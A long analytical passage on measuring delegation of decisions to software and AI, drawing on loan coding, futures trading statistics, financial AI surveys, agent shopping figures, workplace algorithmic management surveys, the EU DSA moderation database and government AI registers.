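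The Agent Delegability Index starts its scale at the agents of October 2026. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño compared it with Webb's measures of exposure to earlier technologies, which match patent text to task descriptions. The index has a correlation of −0.26 with exposure to conventional software and −0.74 with exposure to robots. Occupations suited to earlier automation tend to score lower on the new index, so an index that starts with agents will probably overlook much of what people delegated before agents existed.

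A more careful approach would count every decision that software makes without a person and record whether a written rule, a trained model or an agent made it. Readers could then choose which of these to count as delegation. The Mauna Loa scientists similarly keep and label the hours they exclude from their averages.

### One loan application, coded each way

In an invented case, a plumber applies for a £12,000 loan to buy a van. The lender's software fetches her bank and credit records, and a model trained on past loans estimates her chance of default at 7%. The lender's limit is 5%, so the program recommends refusal. A loan officer has the right to overrule it, but she receives 40 recommendations an hour, which leaves 90 seconds for each, and she sees only the score. The officer confirms the refusal, and the software sends the letter. Before the lender bought the system, an officer spent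 45 minutes on an application like this.

| What is measured | Coding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Yes | The lender uses a model |
| Delegability | Probably level 2, with an accountability barrier | An agent could do most of the file, and someone may have to answer for the result |
| Formal authority | Person | The officer may overrule |
| Real authority | Mostly the software | The officer has neither the time nor the file |
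| Gathering and analysing | High automation | The software does both |
| Choosing | Middle | The software recommends and the officer confirms |
| Acting | High automation | The software sends the letter |
| Decisions delegated | 0 by formal authority, 1 by real authority | |
| Task time | 43.5 of 45 minutes, or 97% | The officer still spends 90 seconds |
| Money | £12,000 requested, £0 lent | A refusal moves no money |
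| Running time | A few seconds | The model is quick |
| Tokens | None | It is not a language model |
| Loss of control | No, for now | The lender can change the limit and still employs people who can assess a loan |

A stricter definition of AI could exclude most of these entries. If only language models and agents count, the lender has not adopted any AI, and the plumber's refusal belongs in the same category as the 1995 rule.

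Small changes to the arrangement affect different rows. If the lender stopped asking the officer to confirm, formal authority would pass to the software, the score for choosing would rise from middle to high and the task-time figure would reach 100%, but the plumber would receive the same letter. If the lender instead gave the officer the full file and twenty minutes to review it, real authority would probably return to her, but adoption, running time and the scores for gathering and analysing would not change.

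## Measuring automated trading and purchases made by AI agents

Financial markets keep better records of automation than almost any other field. Exchanges log every order, and regulators can demand the logs. Even so, figures for the automated share of trading range from about 40% to over 80%, depending on the market, year and definition. Most of these figures don't show whether a person or a program chose the investment.

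### How exchanges mark an order as automated

CME Group, the Chicago company that runs the largest American futures exchanges, makes traders mark each electronic order as manual or automated. A futures contract fixes a price today for something that will change hands later, such as wheat or a basket of shares. Orders can count as automated even when a person decided on the trade. For example, if a fund manager decides to sell 5,000 contracts and has software feed them into the market in small lots, those orders are marked as automated.

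The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets, can analyse the exchange's records. *Automated Trading in Futures Markets* (Haynes and Roberts, 2019), by two CFTC analysts, sorts CME's trades into automated trades, manual trades, and trades that people arranged off the electronic platform, either privately or in a trading pit. The table shows the automated share of volume.

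| Type of futures | Nov 2014 to Oct 2016 | Nov 2016 to Oct 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign exchange | 82.7% | 84.4% |
| Equities | 71.6% | 73.7% |
| Interest rates | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| Metals | 54.1% | 67.6% |
| Energy | 57.5% | 66.5% |
| Agriculture | 48.5% | 55.5% |

Weighted by volume, the groups average about 65% in the earlier period and 70% in the later one. These figures are out of date, since the later period ended in October 2018, before anyone was selling agents built on language models.

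Some of the rise has little to do with software replacing people at a keyboard. The energy figure went up by 9 percentage points, but about half of that came from a fall in off-platform trades, from 11.2% of volume to 6.8%. The automated share also depends on the type of trade. In futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, software handled 77% of ordinary trading volume but only 32% of the volume in spread trades, where a trader buys one contract and sells a related one at the same time. Traders use spreads to move their positions from an expiring contract to the next one, so the automated share drops each time contracts expire.

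Every trade has a buyer and a seller, so the share of trading done by programs can be measured in several ways. In an invented example of 100 equal-sized trades, 45 are between two programs, 40 are between a program and a person, and 15 are between two people. Programs are on both sides of 45% of the trades and on at least one side of 85%, and they account for (90 + 40) ÷ 200 = 65% of all buying and selling. Readers given only one of these percentages need to know which it is.

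Automation's share is higher when measured by trades instead of contracts. According to Gizmodo, another CFTC study from 2019 examined eight futures markets and found that automation accounted for at least 70% of trades in every market except livestock. Haynes and Roberts put the automated share of volume in grains and oilseeds at 55%. Software that splits large orders into small lots makes more trades per contract, which probably explains much of the difference.

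### Shares and currencies

European Union law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer sets some feature of an order, such as whether to place it, when, at what price or in what quantity, with little or no human involvement. Software that only forwards an order to an exchange does not count. Since 2018, investment firms' trade reports have included one field for who made the investment decision and another for who executed the trade, and firms can enter a person or an algorithm in each. National regulators therefore have the data to calculate the share of reported trades that algorithms chose and the share they executed.

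However, they may not all be counting the same thing. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2026) briefed national regulators on areas where their supervision had diverged. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) lists the interpretation of "algorithmic trading" among them, so firms in two member states could fill in the same form differently.

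Since April 2018, Japan has instead required firms that trade at high speed to register, and the Financial Services Agency's *Trends in High-Speed Trading* (2025) covers this trading up to June 2025. Speed is a poor measure of how much control a firm has handed to a program. A program that decides once a day which companies' shares to buy may never have to register, although it has taken over a larger decision than one that makes a purchase a few milliseconds faster.

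Many of the figures people repeat for automated share trading are estimates of unclear origin. The TRADE's *Beyond the Data* puts the automated share of trading volume at 60–73% for American shares, 40–50% for European shares and more than 70% for futures. It attributes these numbers to JP Morgan and Bloomberg estimates in a 2022 survey by the Bank for International Settlements. That survey covers currencies and interest-rate derivatives, not shares, so at least part of the attribution must be wrong. The estimates may still be roughly right, but their origin is too unclear for them to serve as a baseline.

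Banks and their customers mostly trade currencies privately, so no central exchange can mark the orders. Every three years, central banks ask the dealers for figures and BIS combines them. In the latest survey (BIS, 2025), authorities in 52 jurisdictions collected data from more than 1,100 banks and other dealers, and put turnover at $9.6 trillion a day in April 2025. Electronic trading made up 59% of the total, about the same as three years earlier, according to BIS's *The FX trade execution landscape* (2025). Lambert (2025), in *A More Electronic FX Market?*, regrets that BIS did not give detailed percentages for each way of trading.

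Electronic trading is a much broader category than automated trading. A company treasurer who asks five banks for a price on her screen and clicks on the best one has traded electronically but made every decision herself. The 59% figure therefore isn't comparable to the CFTC's 84.4% for currency futures, although both describe currencies. The 59% is the more recent of the two official figures but the less useful for measuring delegation.

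### Executing, timing and choosing

When a pension fund buys a million shares in a company, a person or program has to choose the company, decide when to buy, and place the orders. Programs usually place the orders, because splitting a large order by hand is slow and the price may rise if other traders notice a big buyer. An opinion piece in NDTV Profit distinguishes these programs, which work within limits that traders set, from machine-learning systems that generate trading decisions by a logic their operators may not fully understand.

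The table divides 100 invented trades in one market according to who did each step.

| Who chose the investment | Who timed the order | Who executed it | Trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | Person | 30 |
| Person | Person | Algorithm | 12 |
| Person | Algorithm | Algorithm | 40 |
| Statistical model | Algorithm | Algorithm | 15 |
| Language-model agent | Algorithm | Algorithm | 3 |

Algorithms executed 70 of the 100 trades. They chose when to make 58 of them, and in the other 12 a person told the program to buy at once. A statistical model chose the investment in 15 cases and a language-model agent in 3. A report could accurately call this market 70%, 58%, 15% or 3% automated, depending on what it counts, and a headline could use the word "AI" with any of those figures.

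The 70% figure is the easiest to collect but the least useful for predicting what may happen next. If, a year later, people let agents choose the investment in another 10 of the 40 trades, the agents' share would rise from 3% to 13%, while the executed share would stay at 70%.

It is harder to measure who chose a trade, because the exchange receives the order but not the reason for it. For example, a model might rank 500 companies and a manager might pick ten from the top twenty. The firm would probably name the manager on the EU form, but if she never looks further down the list, the model has ruled out 480 companies and she controls only the choice among the remaining twenty.

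Firms' reported uses of AI give a rough idea of how much control they have handed over. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Derivatives Markets* reports that most firms with predictive AI in those markets used it for risk management, fraud detection, operations and compliance. That suggests trading software has mostly executed human choices, although fraud and risk systems also make some decisions, such as which payments to block.

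### Surveys of how much financial AI decides alone

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that 75% of firms used AI, up from 58% in 2022. According to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*, the survey found that 55% of uses involved some automated decision-making. Of these, 24% were semi-autonomous, which would be about 13% of all uses. Semi-autonomous systems made a range of decisions themselves but called on people for critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of uses were fully autonomous.

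The 2% is still the best official figure for autonomous decisions in finance, but it is two years old. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* still relies on the 2024 results and says the FCA and the Bank of England are doing new survey work. The 2024 survey covered only 118 firms, and Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that nearly half of those using AI only partly understood it. A third of the uses came from outside suppliers, so some firms may have had to guess how much those systems decided.

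A more recent industry survey appears to contradict the regulators' findings. CIO Dive reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed AI agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy. So about 58% of all the firms had given agents autonomy, compared with the UK figure of 2%.

The gap is smaller than it looks, because the UK percentage is a share of uses and the other is a share of firms. For example, if 100 firms each had 30 uses of AI, and 58 of those firms had exactly one autonomous use, then 58% of firms would have given AI autonomy but only 1.9% of uses (58 ÷ 3,000) would be autonomous. In this hypothetical case, both surveys would be right. The real gap probably also reflects two years of new products, different countries and different definitions of autonomy.

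Neither percentage is a share of decisions. Suppose that 2 of a bank's 100 uses of AI each approve or block a million card payments a day on their own, and the other 98 each help staff with 1,000 cases a day. Autonomous systems then make up 2% of uses but settle 2,000,000 ÷ 2,098,000 = 95% of the cases. The Stack reports that most AI models in the UK survey had low materiality, meaning roughly that a failure would do little damage, which is somewhat reassuring. Regulators would learn much more if they asked each firm how many cases each system closed last month without a person reviewing them.

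A newer global survey, covered in Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, found that regulators, firms and vendors disagree about the main risks and who is accountable. It also concluded that traditional manual oversight doesn't suit AI, and that errors get harder to detect as decisions become more automated. If so, the number of firms with a human reviewer will be a weak measure of control.

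### Paying through an agent

Shopping can be delegated in the same steps as trading. A shopper can let an agent pay for a kettle she picked, let it buy that kettle once the price falls below £30, or let it choose the kettle itself. Each results in one ordinary payment, and the amount doesn't show how much she delegated.

Payment companies have built systems that could at least identify the agent. In spring 2025 Mastercard and Visa each announced a scheme for purchases by AI agents. The card network issues a token, a substitute card number that works only for the agent, and the customer sets limits such as a maximum price. The token lets the network recognise an agent's payment, much as CME's mark identifies an automated order. But if an agent types its owner's normal card number into a normal checkout page, the network would record a human purchase. Counting token payments would therefore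 underestimate agent purchases by an unknown amount.

Payments between machines are easier to see, but their number is also easier to inflate. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency company, launched a payment system called x402 in 2025. When a program requests data from a website that charges for it, the site replies with a price. The program pays in a digital currency pegged to the dollar, then repeats the request with proof of payment. Each payment can be tiny, and many appear on public blockchains, which are shared ledgers where anyone can count them.

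Anyone can add payments to the ledger. Developers pay themselves to test their software, and the owner of two accounts can send the same dollar back and forth to make a service look busy. Suppose a ledger shows 1,000 payments in a day, of which 600 are tests and 300 are transfers between accounts with one owner. Only the other 100 were purchases. Someone would have to remove the tests and self-transfers before a published count or total value could be used to measure delegation.

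Retailers have a similar problem with automated visitors. Bots, mainly from Meta and Google, made up 27% of traffic to shopping sites on Black Friday 2026, according to Moneycab's *Salesforce* (2026), which relays data from Salesforce, an American company that sells software to retailers. Many bots are crawlers, which read pages for search engines and AI companies and never buy anything. Counting every automated visit as an agent shopping would therefore greatly overstate how much shopping people have delegated to AI.

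### "Influenced" sales and completed purchases

Salesforce also produces some of the largest figures for AI in shopping. Before Cyber Week 2026, the seven days around Black Friday and Cyber Monday, it forecast that AI and agents would influence $75.8 billion of online sales worldwide, 21% of an expected $357 billion. IT Masters Mag's *Cyber Week 2026* (2026) reports these figures and adds that Salesforce combined its own data with other companies' data and used assumptions to extrapolate to the whole retail industry.

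Salesforce said that AI and agents influenced 20% of global orders in the 2025 season through personalised product recommendations and customer-service conversations. That total can include purchases that people chose themselves, such as socks a man buys because the shop's website suggested them next to his new shoes. Online shops were recommending products this way long before chatbots arrived.

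The label then tends to become stronger as the figure is repeated. Salesforce's *AI and agents account for $262 billion of 2025 holiday spend* attributes about a fifth of the season's $1.29 trillion to AI in its headline, while its text refers to AI's "strong influence". A reader who sees only the headline could easily conclude that software did the buying.

In a survey reported by IT Masters Mag, only 8% of consumers had ever allowed AI to buy something for them, although 31% had tried a personal AI agent and almost 20% used AI tools as the starting point for their holiday shopping. Caila Schwartz, who leads Salesforce's research on how shoppers use agents, gave the same 8% figure in an interview the day after Black Friday and said shoppers mostly used AI for discovery and research (KTVU, *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge*).

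The 8% figure is a share of people, so it doesn't measure how often they let an agent buy something. If those people let an agent make one in ten of their Cyber Week purchases and otherwise spent like everyone else, agents would complete 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.8% of sales, or about $2.9 billion of the $357 billion. "Influenced" sales would then be about 26 times as large as sales that an agent completed. The one-in-ten rate is invented and could be far too high or too low.

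Salesforce's past forecasts provide a modest check on its estimates. Salesforce (2025) predicted $73 billion of influenced sales for Cyber Week 2025, and the company later reported $67 billion. An error of that size is normal for a forecast, but Salesforce produced both numbers using its own definition, so the comparison shows only that its method is fairly stable. For the 2026 season, Sostav's *Шопинг-агенты тратят на покупки больше людей*, a Russian report, cites a Salesforce figure of 23% of orders.

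The published comparisons are weak evidence that AI agents raise sales. Before Cyber Week, Salesforce, which sells these agents, said brands with their own shopping agents were growing seven times as fast as competitors without them. After Cyber Week, The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) put the difference at 69%. The two figures may cover different retailers and periods. Companies that can afford to install an agent early may well have been growing faster already.

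Adobe, another software company, uses a more precise measure in *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026), which draws on more than a trillion visits to American retail sites and counts a visit as AI traffic when a person clicks a link in an AI service. Such visits rose by 91% on Cyber Monday 2026. Visitors from AI services were 72% more likely to buy than other visitors and brought in 103% more revenue per visit. These people used AI to find a shop and then bought the product themselves, so Adobe is measuring adoption.

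Its numbers are also all rates of growth or comparisons. Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026) points out that Adobe doesn't give AI's share of visits or revenue, that growth slowed from 670% a year earlier, and that Adobe sells a product for monitoring how brands appear in AI answers. The missing share matters a great deal. If v is the share of visits that come from AI links, and each brings in 2.03 times as much as any other visit, then:

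AI share of revenue = 2.03v ÷ (2.03v + 1 − v)

AI links bring in 4% of revenue if v is 2% and 34% if v is 20%, and Adobe's published figures are consistent with either value of v.

Almost all public figures on AI shopping for the November 2026 season come from two companies that sell AI products to retailers. The only figure close to a count of delegated purchases comes from a survey. Card networks could improve on it by publishing the number and value of payments made with agent tokens, excluding refunds and tests, and how often customers confirmed the purchase before paying.

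### Circuit breakers and other limits

Exchanges and regulators limited automated trading before they had a complete measure of it. On 6 May 2010, an American fund company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. Its staff set the program to keep sales at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed firms bought the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The Dow Jones index of American shares fell as much as about 9% on the day. The futures exchange CME automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

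In the terms of the table above, people chose to sell, and software handled the timing and execution. A measure that counted only investment choices would have classified this sale as human, and one that counted only execution would have grouped it with thousands of harmless sales.

The five-second pause is a small circuit breaker, a rule that stops trading when prices move too far. Exchanges in the United States adopted market-wide breakers after the crash of October 1987 and later tightened them. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. A fall of 13% triggers a second pause, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The two smaller limits don't apply late in the afternoon. The breakers stopped trading four times in March 2020, when the pandemic hit the markets. The rules use only prices, so exchanges can apply them without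 knowing how many of the sellers are programs.

Other limits act before an order reaches the market. The ESMA briefing covers these pre-trade controls, which are meant to catch erroneous orders and faulty systems that could disrupt the market. For example, a firm might block any order above a certain size. An agent's spending cap works the same way. A cap of £50 an order protects a customer from a mistaken £5,000 order, whether the agent does 1% of her shopping or all of it.

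A trading limit can do harm if it is set at the wrong level. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after 7%. Chinese share prices often moved that much. The breaker closed the market on two of its first four days, and many observers thought traders had rushed to sell before it could lock them in. Regulators then suspended it. American exchanges had been adjusting their thresholds for decades and had a long record of daily prices to consult.

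Circuit breakers are suited to dangers that show up in prices within minutes and that a short pause can interrupt. Gradual change does not trigger them, so the share of investments that agents choose could rise from 3% to 90% over ten calm years without a halt. A halt also helps only if people can use it. A trading desk can find and switch off a faulty program in fifteen minutes if someone there already understands it, since that is much too little time to train someone.

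## Measuring AI decisions in workplaces, platforms and public offices

Outside finance, few organisations record whether a person or a program made each decision, so researchers have to ask employers and workers, count the systems that governments list, or look for signs of machine writing in official documents. Social media is an exception, because European law requires platforms to file a record each time they restrict a post and to state how far they automated the decision.

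### Asking managers and asking workers

Software now does part of many managers' work, such as setting shifts, assigning tasks, and timing and scoring workers. Researchers call this algorithmic management. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries and asked which of 15 such tools their firms had. Four of the tools instruct workers, seven monitor them and four evaluate them. The table shows, for each kind, the percentage of managers whose firms had at least one tool.

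| | Any tool | Instructing | Monitoring | Evaluating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

The OECD attributes the high rates to the broad definition, which includes software that only collects data about workers and tools that don't use AI. A firm with an electronic time clock would probably qualify. Tools that can harm workers are less common. Across all six countries, 23% of firms had software that rewards good performance and 14% had software that sanctions poor performance.

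The European Commission surveyed 70,316 workers in all 27 EU member states by calling random mobile numbers in late 2024 and early 2025. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey, and the Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) gives the main results. Software allocates the working hours of 24% of workers and the tasks of 21%. In Poland, it allocates the tasks of 40%. Across the EU, digital tools track the hours of 37% of workers, and only 2% are subject to every main type of digital monitoring and algorithmic management.

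In four large European countries, 69% of managers report that their firms use software to instruct workers, while about a quarter of European workers say that software sets their hours. Both figures can be right, because a firm may use such software for only some of its workers. Suppose, for example, that 100 firms employ 100 people each, and 79 of them use software to set the shifts of 30 people each. Then 79% of firms use the software, but it covers only 2,370 of the 10,000 workers, or 24%.

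The remaining difference has several likely causes. The 69% covers firms in four countries that use any of four kinds of tool, which allocate schedules, allocate activities, allocate clients or give task instructions. The 24% covers only automatic scheduling, across the whole EU. The employer survey also leaves out businesses too small to have a middle manager, while the worker survey includes some self-employed people. Managers may know about software that their staff never see. Workers can also overstate automation. They are asked whether a device such as a phone or an app automatically allocates their shifts, and someone whose manager draws up the rota by hand and sends it through an app could easily answer yes.

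Managers' answers can also make their firms look better than they are. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, points out that 63% of firms in the employer survey said they consulted workers about these tools, but that these firms mainly consulted managers. TUAC has an interest in making this point, but it is still a reason to ask both managers and workers.

The share also depends heavily on which workers are surveyed. When Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, and the European Labour Authority surveyed people who work through online platforms, three-quarters reported constant time tracking and half said their screens were monitored. Platform workers are a small part of the labour force, and applying their figures to all European workers would roughly double the estimated rate of time tracking.

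None of these surveys measures the share of management decisions that software makes. A worker whose shifts come from a program every week gives the same answer as one who got a single automatic shift last year. Scheduling programs could provide a better figure, since they store how many shifts they proposed and how many a manager changed before the rota went out.

### A survey question that changed

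Changing a survey question can make even a good series of results hard to compare over time. The U.S. Census Bureau has asked American businesses about AI for several years in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, and it publishes the results every two weeks. Each firm in the sample answers once every 12 weeks for a year. According to the National Academies, about 117,000 businesses responded over one period when the survey included extra questions on AI, a response rate of around 10%. The Bureau weights the answers to represent the whole country, but weighting cannot fully correct the results if firms with a particular interest in AI are more or less willing to reply.

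The survey originally asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services. EIG, an American think tank, reports that the share saying yes rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, which adds uses such as marketing and bookkeeping. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the Bureau, puts the share at 18% for November 2025 to January 2026.

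Most of that jump comes from the new wording. On the old wording, the share rose by 5.4 percentage points in about 20 months, or 0.27 points a month. At that pace it would have reached roughly 10.8% by December 2025, so the broader question probably added about 7 of the 8 extra points. This estimate assumes steady growth.

Drawing a single line from 2024 requires joining the two series, and the result depends on the method. If the new question always yields 18 ÷ 10.8 = 1.67 times as many firms as the old one, the figure for early 2024 becomes 4.6 × 1.67 = 7.7%, and AI use has more than doubled since. If it always adds 7.2 points, the figure becomes 11.8%, and use has grown by about half. The data can't show which assumption is closer to the truth. Asking some firms both questions for a few months would largely have settled this, just as overlapping measurements at Mauna Loa let scientists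 compare Scripps's readings with NOAA's.

Under the new wording, growth looks gradual. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the AI use rate ranged from 17% to 20% between December 2025 and early May 2026, ending at 19.8%. The rate was 39.7% in the information sector and around 14% in retail. Use grew significantly among firms with at least 20 employees but not among smaller ones. By summer 2026, the national rate had reached 22%, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

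The working paper's 18% figure rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, because large firms use AI more. Workers use AI in their tasks at 23% of firms. This is higher than the share of firms that report using AI in a business function, because some employees use it without a formal decision by the company.

All of these measure adoption. The working paper comes closer to measuring delegation, reporting that 66% of users rely on AI only to help people with tasks. If that share applies to the 18% of firms that use AI in a business function, the other third of users make up about 6% of all firms. Each of those firms may have handed over only one small task.

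### Europe's database of moderation decisions

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's 2022 law on online platforms, produces data of a much better kind. A platform that removes a post, hides it, suspends an account or stops payments to a user must tell that user why, in a document called a statement of reasons. It must also send a copy, without personal details, to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. The European Commission's *API and Schema* sets out what each record contains. These fields matter most for measuring delegation:

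| Field | Possible entries |
|---|---|
| Automated detection | Yes or no |
| Automated decision | Fully, partially or not automated |
| Restriction | For example removal, demotion, a label or an account suspension |
| Ground | Illegal content, or content that breaks the platform's own terms |
| Dates | When the user posted the content and when the restriction began |
| Facts | Free text of up to 5,000 characters |

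Separate fields for detection and decision are a strength, because a record can show that software found a post and a person then decided what to do about it. Of the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish, the detection field covers gathering and analysing information, and the decision field covers choosing. However, the decision field's middle entry, "partially automated", can describe a moderator who studied the post for ten minutes or one who clicked "confirm" in a second.

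In early September 2026 the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3,804,771,378 statements from 367 active platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. It classed 43% of them as fully automated. This is one of very few public figures that give machine decisions as a share of all decisions of the same kind.

The 43% is still a poor summary of European platforms. Maynard, a developer who built a search tool for the data, found in the blog post *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions* that Google Shopping files the large majority of all statements. Nearly all of them concern product listings that don't belong on the service. Maynard's total of a couple of billion statements a month is about three times what the Commission's counter implies, so his numbers should be treated with some caution. Other evidence supports his main point, though. The eight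 largest social media platforms filed 630 million statements in the second half of 2025, about a sixth of the total the Commission later showed for 180 days.

A single company can therefore move the overall figure a long way. In an invented example, one marketplace files 70% of the statements and automates 30% of its decisions, while everyone else together automates 73%. The total is 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 73 = 43%. If the marketplace then automates everything, the total rises to 92%, although nothing has changed for anyone posting on social media. This is why Maynard advises people to choose a platform before they add anything up.

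### Whether the platforms' records are reliable

Platforms fill in the database themselves, and nobody audits the entries. They also publish totals for the same decisions twice a year, so researchers can compare the two. The first large audit, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci's *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), covered 353 million records that eight social media platforms sent in the first 100 days. Tessa, Amram and colleagues' *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) describes an earlier finding that Facebook and Instagram disclosed extensive fully automated moderation in their own reports but marked no decision as fully automated in the database.

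From July 2025 the Commission required a common format for the reports and matched their categories to those in the database, partly so that people could check one against the other. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) did this for the same eight platforms, comparing all 630.27 million records for the second half of 2025 with the companies' reports. The table gives the number of actions, in millions, that platforms took on their own initiative against content that broke their terms, and its two columns should match.

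| Platform | Database | Company's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| YouTube, excluding adverts | 0.17 | 29.95 |

Facebook's figures differ by about 7%. YouTube's report contains 176 times as many actions as its database records.

The entries on automation vary even more. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated, while Facebook and Instagram marked none. X, formerly Twitter, marked nearly all of its decisions as made without automation, but it dated practically all of them to the day the user posted the content, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. Pinterest marked 99% of its decisions as partially automated but reported very high levels of full automation elsewhere.

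YouTube reported far more automation in its decisions about adverts than its records showed. Missing records can't explain the difference, because the numbers of decisions in the report and the records agree to within 2%. Trujillo and colleagues measured the difference in automation with Cohen's h, a statistic that is 0 when two shares are equal and about 3.14 when one is 0% and the other 100%. It was 1.5, roughly equivalent to a gap between 10% and 77%.

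Trujillo and colleagues had no access to the platforms' internal logs, so they can show that two figures conflict but not which is correct. They suspect that separate teams at some companies prepare the database records and the reports, and interpret the rules differently. They want the Commission to define full, partial and no automation more precisely and to check files automatically before publication. Until then, the database can support a statement such as "TikTok says that software alone made 91% of its decisions", but a ranking of platforms by automation would partly reflect differences in how they report.

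The records can also arrive late or change afterwards. X took a median of 31 days to submit a record, and TikTok nearly 18. The European Commission's *General FAQ* warns that its data quality checks may alter the database and that its retention rules may change, so researchers who want a long series should save copies.

### Decisions the database leaves out

Platforms file a record only when they restrict something, so the records omit decisions to leave a post alone, most of which software also makes. Suppose a program scans a million posts, leaves 990,000 online, removes 8,000 and sends 2,000 to moderators, who remove half of them. The database receives 9,000 records, of which 8,000 (89%) are fully automated, but software settled 998,000 of the million cases (99.8%). Which figure is right depends on whether leaving a post alone counts as a decision. Under the definition of delegation used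 here, it probably does if a person would otherwise have looked at the post. For most posts nobody would have, because no company could employ enough moderators.

The quality of those unseen decisions is hard to judge from the published scores. The new reports give each system's accuracy (the share of all cases it classifies correctly) and recall (the share of rule-breaking content it catches). YouTube reports 98.9% accuracy and 0.15% recall for user content. The recall figure may be a reporting error, but both figures could be correct. If 100 posts in 10,000 break the rules, a program that never flags anything has 99% accuracy and zero recall.

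Users can challenge restrictions, and the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years. If platforms filed statements at the 2026 rate for both years, the reversals would equal about 0.3% of the statements. The low rate could mean that nearly all the decisions were correct or that few users complained. It can't show whether automated decisions are worse than human ones unless the Commission publishes reversals separately for each entry in the automation field.

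### Registers of government AI

Governments mostly publish lists of systems rather than records of decisions. The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, mandatory for central departments since 2024, gives public bodies a form for describing a tool, its data, its place in the decision process and the role of staff. Entries in the Dutch Algorithm Register also have a field for human intervention. The register opened in December 2022, after a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring model. American federal agencies have published yearly inventories of their AI uses since an executive order of December 2020, though the order exempts defence and intelligence systems.

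The American inventory for 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses of AI, over twice as many as a year earlier, and agencies classed 227 of them as affecting people's rights or safety. The count can rise even if government use of AI does not, because agencies report more thoroughly, new instructions widen the definition, or one office splits a single system into four entries. The White House issued new reporting rules that same year.

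A count of systems also has no denominator. The share of an agency's decisions that AI makes is:

(n₁ × s₁ + n₂ × s₂ + …) ÷ N

n is the number of cases each system handles in a year, s is the fraction it settles without a person, and N is the total number of cases the agency decides. A register gives the number of terms in the bracket but not n, s or N. Each row in the invented example below is one agency.

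| | Systems in the register | Cases software settles alone | All cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum service | 12 | 600 | 60,000 | 1% |
| Tax office | 1 | 9,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 90% |

Anyone who judged by the register would conclude that the museum service had handed over twelve times as much as the tax office.

*Don't Tread on Me*, an opinion paper from the Stimson Center, an American think tank, argues that Congress should require agencies to publish inventories of the AI they use in decisions, along with the criteria, the known limitations and how to appeal. This information would help people contest decisions. To measure delegation, each entry would also need to show how many cases the system was used in each year, how many of those outcomes staff changed, and how many cases the agency handled in total. Most agencies already count their cases for their budgets, so the main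 extra work would be recording who settled each one.

The registers still show researchers where to look. A researcher could draw a random sample of entries and request the number of cases for each, which would give a rough estimate for the whole government. The estimate would miss any system that an agency had failed to list.

### Decisions that AI helps to write

Register entries and legal rules are usually written on the assumption that an official decides and software assists. But an AI system can write most of the document that the official signs, and cases of this have been found in several kinds of office.

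In July 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers in the cases noticed serious errors, including invented quotations. In October the judges told Senator Charles Grassley that their staff had used AI tools while drafting, ChatGPT in one chambers and Perplexity in the other. Nobody would have had a reason to ask about an accurate AI-written ruling, so the known cases are a biased sample and weak evidence of how often courts use AI to draft rulings.

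American courts have used software to inform decisions for much longer. The commercial program COMPAS estimates the chance that a defendant will reoffend, and some judges consult its score when sentencing. The Stimson Center describes this as delegating a life-altering judgment to software whose method outsiders cannot inspect. That description overstates the software's role if the judge weighs the score against everything else in the file, but it may be accurate if the judge almost always follows the score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the use of COMPAS while acknowledging that the program was opaque.

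The British Home Office tested an AI program that summarises asylum interviews for the caseworkers who decide claims. Its 2025 evaluation found that the program saved 23 minutes a case, but that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, so the team removed them from the trial. A caseworker who reads only the summary still decides the claim, but the program determines which of the applicant's statements she sees.

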